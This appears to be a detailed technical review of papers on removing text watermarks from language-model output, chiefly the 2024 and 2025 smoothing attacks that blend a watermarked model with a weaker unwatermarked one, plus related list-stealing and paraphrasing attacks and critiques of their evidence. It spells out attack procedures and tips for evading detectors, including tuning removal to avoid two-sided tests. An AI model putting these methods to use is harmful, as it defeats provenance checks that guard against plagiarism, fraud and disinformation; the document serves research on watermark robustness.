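# Watermark smoothing attacks: removing text watermarks with a weaker language model

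## How text watermarks work and what counts as removing one

Chang, Hassani and Shokri (2024), in *Watermark Smoothing Attacks against Language Models*, showed that someone with a small, unwatermarked language model can use it to remove much of the hidden statistical mark from a larger model's output. The paper's two versions describe different attacks. In the July 2024 version, the attacker infers which words the watermark favours. In the February 2025 version (Chang, Hassani and Shokri, 2025), which appeared in the Findings of EMNLP that November, the attacker replaces words where the large model's predictions are uncertain.

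A text watermark is a bias in a model's choice of words, too slight for a reader to notice, that a detector with a secret key can recognise. It lets a provider test whether a text came from its model, which matters for plagiarism, fraud and fake news. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described SynthID-Text, the scheme Google uses in its Gemini models, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will carry a version of the same scheme to comply with the European Union's AI Act. In 2025, Chang and his co-authors tested their attack on ten watermarks, including SynthID, using open models on their own hardware rather than commercial services.

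### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Llama 2, the main target in the 2024 experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each step the model gives every one of them a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(l(v)) / Σ exp(l(v′))

Here l(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many systems draw only from the most likely tokens, either a fixed number of them (top-k sampling) or the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 90% (top-p sampling).

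The best-known watermark does little more than add a constant to some tokens' logits. Because softmax exponentiates logits, this multiplies each of those tokens' weights by a fixed factor, which is about 7.4 when the constant is 2.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, watermark text by changing the model's logits before the softmax. At each step, a pseudorandom function computes a seed from the secret key and the last few tokens. The seed splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, with the rest. The watermark adds a constant δ to every green logit and leaves the red logits unchanged.

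A cruder version in the same paper bans red tokens outright, which fails when a phrase has only one sensible continuation. After "Barack", the next token has to be "Obama", even if that token is red. Adding a constant is gentler. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the values in most of Chang and colleagues' tests, if many words would do and green tokens hold half the probability, the shift raises their share to 88%. But if the model gives a single red token 99%, that token keeps 93% even when every other token is green. The watermark is therefore strongest where the model had a real choice of words, and the 2025 attack depends on this.

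The context width, h, is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. The Unigram scheme has h = 0, so it uses one fixed list for every position in every text. The Kirchenbauer watermark (KGW) usually has h = 1, so the previous token alone determines the list. The group's follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), describes a wider scheme, Self-Hash, in which the four preceding tokens and the candidate token itself determine the list.

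The choice of h trades secrecy against robustness to edits. When h is small, an outsider can learn the scheme by watching which words appear too often after a given context. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that tabulating every list by brute force requires submitting |V|^(1+h) tokens to the detector, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 50,000 for Unigram, 2.5 billion for h = 1 and roughly 3 × 10²³ for a plain context of four. The 2024 attack infers the lists with far less effort by comparing two models. With a wide context, altering one token reshuffles the green lists at the next h positions, which damages the watermark well beyond the edit. Self-Hash reduces this damage by using a keyed rule to pick a single nearby token that sets the colour, so an edit disturbs any given later position only some of the time.

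### What the detector counts

The detector needs the key but has no need of the model. It rebuilds the green list at every position, counts the green tokens among the T tokens of the text, and computes a z-score:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unwatermarked text. Suppose a 200-token text contains 130 green tokens, with γ = 0.5. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts above z = 4, a threshold that about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts would exceed by chance. When OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote 200-token texts under their watermark, the average text had 159.5 green tokens (z ≈ 8.4) and 98.4% of the texts were flagged. To evade that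 detector, an attacker has to get rid of about thirty green tokens in an average text.

Chang and colleagues use a lower detection threshold than the original, and just under 1% of unwatermarked texts exceed it. If the counts follow a normal curve, this threshold corresponds to z ≈ 2.3, or about 117 green tokens out of 200. The lower threshold makes the attacker's task harder.

Detection also depends on length, because a surplus of green tokens too small to distinguish from chance in a short text becomes detectable in a long one. If 55% of tokens are green where chance gives 50%, z reaches 4 after 1,600 tokens. The texts in the 2025 experiments were 200 tokens long, so an attack that leaves a small surplus can evade detection in them but still be detected in a longer text such as an essay.

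### Watermarks that keep the average unchanged

The green list changes the model's probabilities, whereas a distortion-free watermark leaves them unchanged when averaged over all secret keys. The key supplies the randomness used to choose each token. In Gumbel sampling, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the key and the recent tokens give each candidate v a number u(v) between 0 and 1, and the system picks the token with the smallest value of −log u(v) / P(v). (The 2025 texts print "argmax" here, which is a sign error.) Across all keys, token v is chosen with probability exactly P(v). Under any one key, the choice is fixed in advance and tends to have a high u, and the detector adds up this evidence over the text. SynthID uses a tournament instead. As Dathathri and colleagues describe it, the system draws 2^m candidates from the model's own distribution and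 pairs them off over m rounds. In each round, a keyed function gives every token a 0 or a 1, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose that in a single round the model gives "big" 60% and "large" 40%. The two draws differ 48% of the time, and the key can affect the result only then. If the key scores "big" higher, the probability of "big" rises to 84%. If it scores "large" higher, that probability falls to 36%, and if it scores them equally, it stays at 60%. Since the first two cases are equally common among keys, the average is still 60%.

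### What an attacker has to achieve

Anyone can destroy a watermark by ruining the text, so Chang and colleagues (2024) require the attacker to obtain text that the target model (the stronger, watermarked one) could have produced without its watermark. The text must evade the detector and keep the target model's quality.

In *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026) count an attack as successful only if the detector misses the rewritten text and the rewrite preserves a set percentage of the content, 90% in their headline results. Requiring the rewrite to preserve quality can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), chains of automated edits removed watermarks 26% of the time, but the figure fell to 10% once people reviewed the quality of the edited text.

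Diaa and colleagues can compare each rewrite with the marked text it came from. In smoothing, the attacker intervenes while the text is being written, so there need not be a marked original. The quality of the output has to be judged on the finished text alone, or against what the target model would have written without a watermark.

This is the main difference between smoothing and most earlier attacks, which reword a finished text. Rewording leaves much of the watermark in place because paraphrasers reuse phrases, including the green tokens in them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a paraphrasing model, rewrite watermarked text. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. Volunteers who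 rewrote passages by hand weakened the watermark more, but the detector could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, even with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

A smoothing attacker sees how the target model rates the candidates for the next token and influences which one is chosen, so there are no watermarked phrases already in place to work around. However, this attacker needs more from the provider than text. The 2024 attack uses the target model's ranking of tokens and assumes that the attacker knows the type of watermark and its context width, though not γ or δ. The 2025 attack needs only the top-K probabilities, those of the K most likely next tokens (K = 10 by default), which some model services return.

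### Why the attacker's own model is weak

Smoothing a green-list watermark also requires a second, unwatermarked model, called the reference model, which the attacker runs. Chang and colleagues assume that it is weaker than the target. As Kirchenbauer and colleagues explained in 2023, an attacker with an equally strong model could generate the text directly and would not need the watermarked model. The 2025 experiments paired targets with weaker reference models. OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, was the reference for OPT models with 1.3 to 30 billion.

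The assumption also means that an attack succeeds only if the smoothed text is better than what the reference model writes on its own. Otherwise, the attacker gains nothing from using the target model.

The rival attack in the same experiments does not meet the assumption. It used GPT-3.5-turbo to paraphrase the output of models as small as OPT-1.3B, and someone with access to GPT-3.5-turbo has little reason to start from OPT-1.3B. The attack is a fair test of how much of a watermark a strong paraphraser can remove, but weaker evidence of what a realistic attacker would do.

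### How the experiments measure success

The detection rate is the share of texts that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag at most about 1% of unwatermarked texts. A rate near 100% means the watermark is intact. At a rate of about 1%, the detector flags attacked text no more often than text that never had a watermark.

For quality, both versions of the paper rely on perplexity, which records how surprising a text is to a separate scoring model:

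perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(vₜ))

Here p(vₜ) is the probability that the scoring model assigned to the token at position t. A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers usually take lower perplexity to mean more fluent text, although it doesn't always match the quality of the writing. In the 2025 experiments, Chang and colleagues used OPT-2.7B to score the OPT texts. Unwatermarked text from OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 11.39, and text from the reference model OPT-125M had 19.57. With the KGW watermark, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B's text rose to 14.61, so by this measure the watermark itself lowers quality somewhat.

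Repetition also lowers perplexity, because a scoring model finds a repeated phrase easy to predict. The 2025 version therefore adds diversity, a score based on how often sequences of two, three and four tokens recur; a higher score means more varied text. For example, the Gumbel watermark lowered the perplexity of OPT-1.3B's text from 11.39 to 2.96, which would look like a large improvement by itself. But diversity also fell, from 8.22 to 4.35, because the watermarked model tended to repeat itself.

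## The 2024 attack: inferring the favoured tokens by comparing two models

An attacker who knew the green list and δ could undo the watermark exactly by subtracting δ from every green logit. The July 2024 attack approximates this without knowing the key, δ or γ. The attacker first compares the target model with the reference model to estimate how likely each token is to be green. Then, while generating text, the attacker relies mostly on the reference model for tokens that look green and on the target model for the rest.

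### Separating the watermark from ordinary disagreement

After "Why is the sky", any reasonable model ranks "blue" far above "@". Further down the ranking, a large model and a small one often disagree, but their disagreement over a given token usually changes from prompt to prompt. The watermark, by contrast, uses the same green list and adds the same δ to every green token whenever the last h tokens are the same, whatever came before them. With h = 1, for example, a question about the president and one about football lead to the same green list for the next token if both end in "2010".

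Chang and colleagues therefore average the difference between the two models over many prompts that share their last h tokens:

s(v) = average over prompts of [R_target(v) − R_reference(v)]

R(v) is the position of token v relative to the rest of the vocabulary. It can be the token's rank, or the number of standard deviations its logit is above the mean. Averaging over prompts cancels most of the ordinary disagreement between the two models, which leaves green tokens with high scores and red tokens with low ones. It can't remove disagreement that is the same in every prompt, so a token that the small model always underrates will look green. The method assumes that such tokens are rare.

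The experiments support that assumption, at least for Unigram. Chang and colleagues compared Llama2-7B-Chat with TinyLlama, a model with roughly a billion parameters, at 3,000 positions in text. The resulting score separated green tokens from red ones with an AUC of 0.97. Ranks worked about as well as logits. For OPT-6.7B, the AUC was 0.999 with OPT-1.3B as the reference, 0.978 with OPT-350M and 0.987 with OPT-125M, which is about one-fiftieth the size of the target. The paper concludes that accuracy improves as the reference model gets closer to the target, although OPT-350M did worse than the smaller OPT-125M.

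The number of queries the attack needs depends on what the provider reveals. Each of the 3,000 "queries" in this experiment returned the target model's ranking of the whole vocabulary, which someone running an open model can get directly. For services that return only the five most likely tokens, Chang and colleagues point to an existing technique that recovers a full ranking in |V|/(K−1) queries, where |V| is the vocabulary size and K is the number of tokens returned. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, that is 8,000 queries per position, or 24 million for all 3,000. They report an AUC above 0.9 with a few hundred positions, but even 200 would take 1.6 million queries.

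### Blending the two models

Since the attacker doesn't know γ, there is no obvious score at which to separate green from red. The attack uses a sliding scale instead. Each token gets a confidence w(v), which is the share of the vocabulary whose inference score is no higher than its own. The attacker then blends the logits:

attacked logit(v) = (1 − w(v)) · target logit(v) + w(v) · reference logit(v)

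The reference model supplies 90% of the logit for a token at the 90th percentile, but only 10% for a token at the 10th percentile.

Suppose two tokens each have a true logit of 3.0 in the target model and 2.5 in the reference model. One is green, so the watermark raises its target logit to 5.0. The last column below shows how often the model would choose the green token if these were the only candidates.

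| | Green logit | Red logit | Green token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Watermark | 5.00 | 3.00 | 88% |
| Plain averaging of the two models | 3.75 | 2.75 | 73% |
| Attack, with w = 0.9 (green) and 0.1 (red) | 2.75 | 2.95 | 45% |

Plain averaging leaves a gap of 1.0, half of the original push. The attack overshoots and makes the green token slightly less likely than it would have been without a watermark. The reason is visible if we write t for the true target logit and r for the reference logit:

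green − red = (1 − w_green)·δ − (w_green − w_red)·(t − r)

The first term is the remaining push, here 0.2. The second is a penalty of 0.4 that arises because the green token loses most of the target model's higher logit while the red token keeps it.

The size of that penalty is partly arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of a model's logits does not change that model's own probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But in the blend, adding a constant to the target's logits raises red tokens more than green ones. The inference score can use standardised logits, but the blending formula does not put the two models' logits on a common scale, so whether the attack removes too little or too much of the watermark depends on the pair of models.

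### Results with one fixed green list

Chang and colleagues tested the attack on Unigram with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5. They had the models continue each passage in OpenGen, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, for up to 300 tokens, and measured perplexity with Mistral-7B. As a further baseline, they used the reference model to paraphrase the finished watermarked text.

| Text | Llama2-7B: perplexity | Mean z | Detected | OPT-6.7B: perplexity | Mean z | Detected |
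|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, no watermark | 4.29 | −1.05 | 1.2% | 9.27 | 0.19 | 1.0% |
| Reference model alone | 11.32 | −0.72 | 0.5% | 24.23 | 0.21 | 0.8% |
| Target, watermarked | 5.91 | 5.30 | 69.5% | 11.14 | 9.91 | 98.0% |
| Paraphrase by reference model | 9.40 | 2.60 | 32.0% | 20.66 | 1.11 | 4.0% |
| Plain averaging | 4.62 | 3.30 | 39.4% | 12.85 | 6.03 | 92.0% |
| 2024 attack | 4.05 | −2.61 | 0.7% | 11.09 | −3.83 | 0.0% |

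The strongest evidence in the 2024 version is that the detector flagged almost none of the attacked texts, while their perplexity stayed far below that of the reference model's own writing. Judged by perplexity, the attacker gains some text quality from the target model, and paraphrasing with the weak model loses most of that gain.

Plain averaging also kept perplexity low, but it left 39% of the Llama texts and 92% of the OPT texts detectable, so the attack's success on Unigram depends on inferring the list. The worked example suggests why averaging falls short. Halving the push reduces the green token's share from 88% to 73%, so the surplus over chance falls from 38 points to 23, or about 40%. The measured z-scores fell by about the same proportion, which was far too little to hide most of the OPT texts because their watermark had been very strong.

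The second dataset, LFQA, consists of questions from Reddit. Its detection rates are hard to use because the paper prints identical figures for Llama and OPT. This looks like a copying error, since their watermarked texts had very different mean z-scores, 1.49 for Llama and 7.99 for OPT. After the attack, these fell to −5.09 and −2.76. Perplexity is less informative for OPT here because OPT-125M alone scored 15.95, better than unwatermarked OPT-6.7B at 19.65.

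Strengthening the watermark doesn't help the provider much. When Chang and colleagues varied δ from 1 to 5 on LFQA, larger values made watermarked text easier to detect but also made the green list easier to infer. The detector still caught only about 0.1% of the attacked texts.

### When the list changes with the context

Chang and colleagues also claim success against watermarks whose green list depends on earlier tokens, but the evidence is much thinner. They tested Llama2-7B-Chat on LFQA and reported mean z-scores without detection rates. Before any attack, the watermarked text had a mean z-score of only 2.61 for h = 1, 1.38 for h = 2 and 3.90 for Self-Hash. All three are below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, so there was little watermark to remove. The scores were probably low because Llama's answers to these questions were very predictable, with a perplexity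 of 2.31, which left the watermark few choices to influence.

Some other figures are odd. Unwatermarked text should average close to zero, yet it scored 2.45 on the Self-Hash detector, so the watermark accounted for only about 1.5 of the 3.90. Plain averaging raised the score for h = 2 from 1.38 to 2.93, which is hard to explain except as noise or a problem in the set-up.

The attack lowered all three scores, to −4.89, −4.86 and 1.54. But for h = 1 it also raised perplexity from 2.58 to 3.99. That is still well below TinyLlama's 7.35, so the attacker gains something, although quality visibly drops. The 2025 attack has stronger results for h = 1, on text with a clearly detectable watermark.

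A wider context also gives the attacker more lists to infer. Unigram has one, while a scheme with context width h has up to |V|^h, which for Llama 2 is 32,000 at h = 1 and about a billion at h = 2. An attacker can infer lists only for the contexts that occur in the text, but each new context needs its own average over many prompts. Chang and colleagues averaged over 100 prefixes when they plotted the scores for these schemes. With 100 prefixes per context, a 300-token text with no repeated contexts would need 30,000 full rankings from the target model.

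### Two other ways to find the list

Two other attacks infer the green list without comparing the models' logits. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) used only the text that the target produced. They collected 30,000 responses, at an estimated cost of $42, and looked for tokens that followed a given context more often than in another model's text. They then steered a paraphraser away from those tokens. This raised the paraphraser's success rate on long texts with the Self-Hash watermark from almost zero to over 80%. The number of contexts was a problem for them too, and they got around it partly by exploiting the fact that a single nearby token sets the colour in Self-Hash.

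*De-mark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) asks the target model to choose at random between two words. A consistent preference shows that one word is green and the other red, and its size gives an estimate of δ. The attacker can then subtract the estimated δ directly, without a reference model. For Llama 3.1 8B with h = 3, the detection rate at a 0.1% false alarm rate fell from 89% to 2% on book reports. Removal requires the top-K probabilities and many queries. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured De-mark's generation time at more than 30 times the normal on three of four benchmarks, and about 10 times on the fourth.

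*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks of this kind on KGW, including these two. When the output also had to pass an automatic quality check, the attacks often did worse than having a language model rewrite the text, which doesn't require knowing the list of favoured tokens.

### Too few green tokens

In most of the tests, the 2024 attack pushed the green count well below what chance would give. A z-score of −5 in a 300-token text means about 107 green tokens, compared with the 150 expected by chance. If the counts followed the detector's formula exactly, fewer than one in three million unwatermarked texts would score that low.

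Green-list detectors do not flag this because they typically use a one-sided test, which looks only for too many green tokens, as *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025) notes. Chang and colleagues conclude from the low scores that catching attacked text would require a high false alarm rate. That follows only for a one-sided detector, since one that also looked for too few green tokens might catch some of the attacked text.

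Chang and colleagues did not test such a detector, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. Suppose the provider adds a lower threshold that flags 1% of unwatermarked texts, and that scores are normally distributed. On OpenGen, this would catch about 80% of the attacked OPT texts but fewer than 1% of the attacked Llama texts. On LFQA, it would catch about half of the attacked texts from each model. The Llama result on OpenGen is poor because the z-scores of unwatermarked Llama text had a standard deviation of 2.82, where the formula assumes 1. Unigram is prone to this because a few common words that happen to be red can lower the score of an entire text. The provider would therefore have to calibrate a two-sided test on real text, and the test would add false alarms.

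Attacks that infer the list often overshoot. After Jovanović and colleagues attacked KGW with h = 1, the median p-value was about 1, meaning that nearly all unwatermarked texts would contain more green tokens. Wu and colleagues counted the Water-Bag watermark as removed after the De-Mark attack left a z-score of −10.7, about as far below zero as the intact watermark's score had been above it. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar problem in images. Detectors trained to spot the traces of each of six removal attacks recognised at least 99% of that attack's outputs, with a target false alarm rate of 1%.

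A careful attacker could try to bring the excess of green tokens closer to zero by adjusting how much of the estimated push De-Mark subtracts. When Chen and colleagues subtracted it once from Llama 3.1 8B's stories, the median p-value was 0.05, so the texts still had slightly too many green tokens. Subtracting it twice gave a median of 0.994, so the texts had clearly too few. An amount between the two would make the count look ordinary.

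Milis, Sander and colleagues (*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, 2026) show how much this can matter, using a different test for tampering. In their scheme, the provider watermarks text with two keys, publishes a detector for only one, and checks whether the public signal is suspiciously weak compared with the private one. They simulated an attacker who replaced words until the public p-value was well past the detection threshold. The test caught 99.4% of the texts that had evaded the watermark detector when the attacker overshot the threshold by a factor of 1,000, but only 0.3% when the factor was 100.

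## The 2025 attack: replacing tokens where the model is unsure

In the 2025 attack, the attacker estimates how sure the target model is of each next token and relies on the reference model where the target is unsure. The attacker doesn't try to identify green tokens, and so avoids the most demanding step of the 2024 attack, which was estimating the green list separately for every context.

Chang and colleagues justify the method with three claims:

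1. The watermark leaves most of its trace at positions where the model is unsure.
2. It also distorts the model's probabilities most at those positions.
3. At those positions, a small unwatermarked model is about as close to the original model as the watermarked model is.

If all three are true, an attacker can remove most of the watermark with little loss of quality by using the small model to choose the uncertain tokens.

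### Where the watermark leaves its trace

Let P be the probability that the original model gives to all the green tokens together at some position. The watermark multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ, which raises the chance of a green token by

S = P(1−P)(e^δ−1) / (1 + (e^δ−1)P)

With δ = 2, S is 0.38 when P = 0.5, which is the rise from 50% to 88% in the earlier examples, and 0.017 when P = 0.98. The main text of the EMNLP version leaves the factor P out of the numerator, which would raise the chance of a green token to 126% at P = 0.5. The appendix has the correct formula.

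The attacker can't see P, because it depends on the secret list, but can estimate the model's confidence. Chang and colleagues define confidence as the sum of the squared next-token probabilities, Σ p(v)². This sum equals 1 when the model is certain and is close to 0 when many tokens are about equally likely. It is unrelated to w(v), the confidence that a token is green in the 2024 attack.

If the green list is a random half of the vocabulary, P averages 0.5 and its variance is a quarter of the model's confidence. With 100 equally likely candidates, the confidence is 0.01 and the standard deviation of P is 0.05. For almost every possible green list, P is then between 0.4 and 0.6, and S is between 0.32 and 0.43. When one token has nearly all the probability, P is close to 0 or 1 and S is small.

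However, confidence only roughly predicts the trace. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the confidence is 0.5 and S averages 0.19. If one token has 70% and the rest is spread over many others, the confidence is almost the same, at 0.49, but S averages 0.27.

Chang and colleagues checked the relation on OPT-1.3B at 400 positions in text from a Wikipedia article about Harry Potter, using δ = 1. The trace shrank as the model's confidence rose, and they found the same pattern for Gumbel sampling and SynthID's tournament. For a tournament with a single round, S = P(1−P), which gives the 24-point shifts in the earlier example of "big" and "large".

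The link between uncertainty and detection was already known. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens that depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. For their 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, the bound was 142, somewhat below the average they observed. Most of the texts their detector missed were predictable. It missed none of the 375 texts, out of 500, with the most spread-out predictions.

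An attacker can also exploit this weakness without seeing the target's probabilities. *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts from finished text and guesses which tokens carry the watermark from how surprising each one is. A model then rewrites the text, targeting those tokens. The paper reports success rates of nearly 100% against seven watermarks, for $0.88 per million tokens.

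### How close the small model comes

To measure distortion, Chang and colleagues use the total variation distance between the original probabilities p and the watermarked probabilities q:

D = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. For a green-list watermark, D equals S, because every green token gains probability and every red token loses it, so the total probability moved is the increase in the green share. The claim that distortion and detectability rise together is therefore true by definition for these watermarks, and the paper's plot of one against the other had to show a straight line, apart from measurement error.

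The evidence for the claim about the small model is weak. When OPT-1.3B was unsure, its distance from OPT-125M looked about the same as its distance from its own green-list version. According to the February version, Chang and colleagues estimated each distance by drawing 100 tokens from each distribution and comparing the frequencies. This method produces large apparent distances when the model is unsure. For example, two samples of 100 tokens from the same distribution, with 100 equally likely tokens, would appear to be about 0.52 apart. With δ = 1, the true distance between the original and the green-list version cannot exceed 0.25. Sampling noise could therefore have hidden a real difference between the two distances. The models were open, so Chang and colleagues could have computed the distances exactly.

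For Gumbel sampling, the small model came closer to the original than the watermarked model did. This is not very surprising, because once the key and context are fixed, Gumbel sampling puts 100% of the probability on one token, which is far from any spread-out distribution.

These problems affect the explanation of why quality should survive. Whether the watermark disappears is a separate matter, which the detection tests measure directly.

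### The mixture rule

The attacker sees only the top-K probabilities, so they have to estimate the model's confidence. Chang and colleagues add up the squares of the visible probabilities and assume the remaining probability is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the ten visible tokens cover 90% of the probability, the error is at most about 0.01. They then rescale the result to a number c between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found on about 200 random prefixes.

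The February version first multiplied the estimate by a correction that depends on γ and δ. The EMNLP version drops this correction, which doesn't change the result because a constant factor cancels when the values are rescaled. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know γ or δ.

For watermarks that change the average probabilities, such as green lists, the attacker draws the next token from a mixture:

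c^α · target + (1 − c^α) · reference

Unlike the 2024 attack, this rule blends probabilities rather than logits and uses one weight for the whole position.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and the green list has half the probability under both models at every position. With δ = 2, the watermark adds about 76 green tokens, for an expected z-score of 10.8. If c = 0.1 throughout and α = 1, the target model supplies a tenth of the mixture, so the watermark adds only about 8 green tokens. The expected z-score falls to 1.1, well below the detection threshold of about 2.3.

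As long as the reference model isn't biased towards green tokens, the expected surplus shrinks towards zero but doesn't become negative. The two-sided test that might catch some texts from the 2024 attack would therefore help little here.

The rule is less effective where the model is moderately confident. If every position offered two equally likely tokens, the expected z-score would be 5.4 before the attack. With c = 0.5 and α = 1, the attack would lower it only to 2.7, so the watermark would still be detectable.

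Since c is at most 1, a larger α makes c^α smaller and gives more weight to the reference model. Chang and colleagues state the opposite in one sentence of their method description and in their table of notation, but their experiments agree with the formula. For Unigram on OPT-1.3B, the detection rate was 42% with α = 0.5, 5% with α = 1 and 0% with α = 2.

### Detection rates

Chang and colleagues took 100 prompts of 30 tokens each from C4, a large collection of web text, and had the models write the next 200 tokens. They used α = 1 and K = 10 except when varying one of them. Besides OPT, they attacked Llama3-8B, using Llama3-1B as the reference, and Qwen2-1.5B, using Qwen2-0.5B. They tested Gumbel and X-SIR only on OPT.

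Before any attack, the detectors caught between 83% and 100% of the watermarked texts. The table gives the percentage they still caught after smoothing or after GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased the text once.

| Watermark | OPT-1.3B: GPT-3.5 | OPT-1.3B: smoothing | Llama3-8B: GPT-3.5 | Llama3-8B: smoothing | Qwen2-1.5B: GPT-3.5 | Qwen2-1.5B: smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
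| Unigram | 53 | 5 | 54 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| SWEET | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| EWD | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| UPV | 34 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X-SIR | 34 | 9 | – | – | – | – |
| DIP | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Unbiased | 3 | 27 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| SynthID | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel | 13 | 9 | – | – | – | – |

The detector caught all the KGW texts from OPT-1.3B before smoothing and none afterwards, a much clearer result than the 2024 attack's. SWEET and EWD also did badly, as the theory predicts, because both rely on the tokens that smoothing replaces. SWEET adds δ only where the model is unsure, and EWD's detector gives more weight to tokens from those positions.

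Unigram on Llama3-8B resisted the attack better, at 24%. A larger α reduced this to 12% but no further, even though the text then came mostly from the unwatermarked reference model. This may be because smoothing draws only from each model's ten most likely tokens, which favours common words. If many of those words happen to be on Unigram's fixed green list, the text will look watermarked whichever model wrote it.

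The 27% detection rate for Unbiased on OPT-1.3B is uncertain, because another table, which compares OPT models of different sizes, gives 4% for the same watermark and model. With 100 texts in each test, the gap is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The higher figure fits better with the results for nearby settings, which were 19% with K = 5 and 29% with K = 7. Giving the attacker more probabilities (a larger K) doesn't always help. Between K = 1 and K = 10, detection rose from 7% to 27% for Unbiased but fell from 18% to 5% for Unigram.

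Chang and colleagues did not test a mixture that gives the reference model the same weight at every position, like the plain averaging in the 2024 experiments. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the attack's success comes from measuring confidence and how much from using a lot of unwatermarked text.

### Smoothing against paraphrasing

Chang and colleagues say that smoothing consistently outperforms paraphrasing, which overstates their results. Across the 26 comparisons in the table, smoothing left fewer detectable texts than paraphrasing in 17, the same number in three, and more in six, all of them for DIP and Unbiased. The two attacks were within four percentage points in 17 comparisons, including the three ties, which is too small a difference to measure reliably with 100 texts. Smoothing beat paraphrasing most clearly against Unigram and X-SIR.

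A stronger or repeated paraphrase can beat smoothing even on Unigram. On OPT-1.3B, two passes through GPT-3.5 or one through GPT-4o brought detection down to 0%, compared with 5% for smoothing. UPV was harder to remove by paraphrasing, with a detection rate of 34% after one pass through GPT-3.5, 23% after two and 24% after three. GPT-4o left it at 51%, while smoothing brought it down to 20%. Translating the text into another language and back gave inconsistent results. For Unigram, the detector caught every text that had gone through Chinese and none that had gone through French.

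Chang and colleagues also compared smoothing with a paraphraser that earlier researchers had trained to evade watermarks. Both attacks reduced detection of Unigram on Llama3-8B to 0%. But this test was easier from the start, because the detector caught only 67% of the texts before any attack, compared with 99% in the main test. Smoothing also used a different reference model. Instead of Llama3-1B, it used the 3-billion-parameter model that the paraphraser was built on, without the evasion training. Because of these differences, the 0% doesn't supersede the 24% in the main results.

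Smoothing's real advantage is that it works with a much smaller model, though it needs the target's probabilities at every step.

### When the service reveals the original probabilities

For distortion-free watermarks, the main procedure works without a reference model. The attacker keeps the target model's token with probability c^α and otherwise draws a new one from the top-K probabilities that the service returns. Chang and colleagues assume that the watermark doesn't affect these probabilities.

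Under that assumption, the result depends more on what the service reveals than on the watermark. In Gumbel sampling, for example, the key affects only which token the service picks, so a token that the attacker draws independently carries no trace of the key. An attacker could remove the watermark completely by redrawing every token, without estimating confidence. The 9% detection rate for Gumbel comes from the tokens that the attacker chose to keep, and it falls to 0% with α = 2. If the service instead returned the probabilities after applying the key, it would give one token a probability of 100%, and redrawing would change nothing.

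Chang and colleagues also tested SynthID with an attacker who does not know the type of watermark and so uses the mixture with a reference model. The detection rate was again 0%. The result is encouraging for the attacker, but it covers only one distortion-free scheme. If the mixture used the target model's original probabilities, as in the main procedure, the output could not have carried SynthID's watermark, whatever the weights.

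DIP and Unbiased are both designed to preserve the model's average probabilities, but the low diversity of the smoothed texts suggests that Chang and colleagues attacked them with the reference-model mixture. Some of those texts remained detectable, so the target model's probabilities must have carried the watermark. Smoothing still removed most of the watermark, but paraphrasing removed more.

### Does a detectable watermark have to lower quality?

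In the February version, Chang and colleagues conclude from the link between distortion and detectability that high detectability and high quality "cannot be achieved at the same time". The EMNLP version limits the claim to watermarks that work token by token.

The conclusion depends on measuring distortion under one fixed key. Suppose again that the original model gives "big" 60% and "large" 40%. Under any one key, Gumbel sampling always picks the same word in this context, so the distance from the original is 0.4 or 0.6. But someone who doesn't know the key still has a 60% chance of getting "big", and neither word makes the text worse. So quality may drop when the distance is large, but it doesn't have to.

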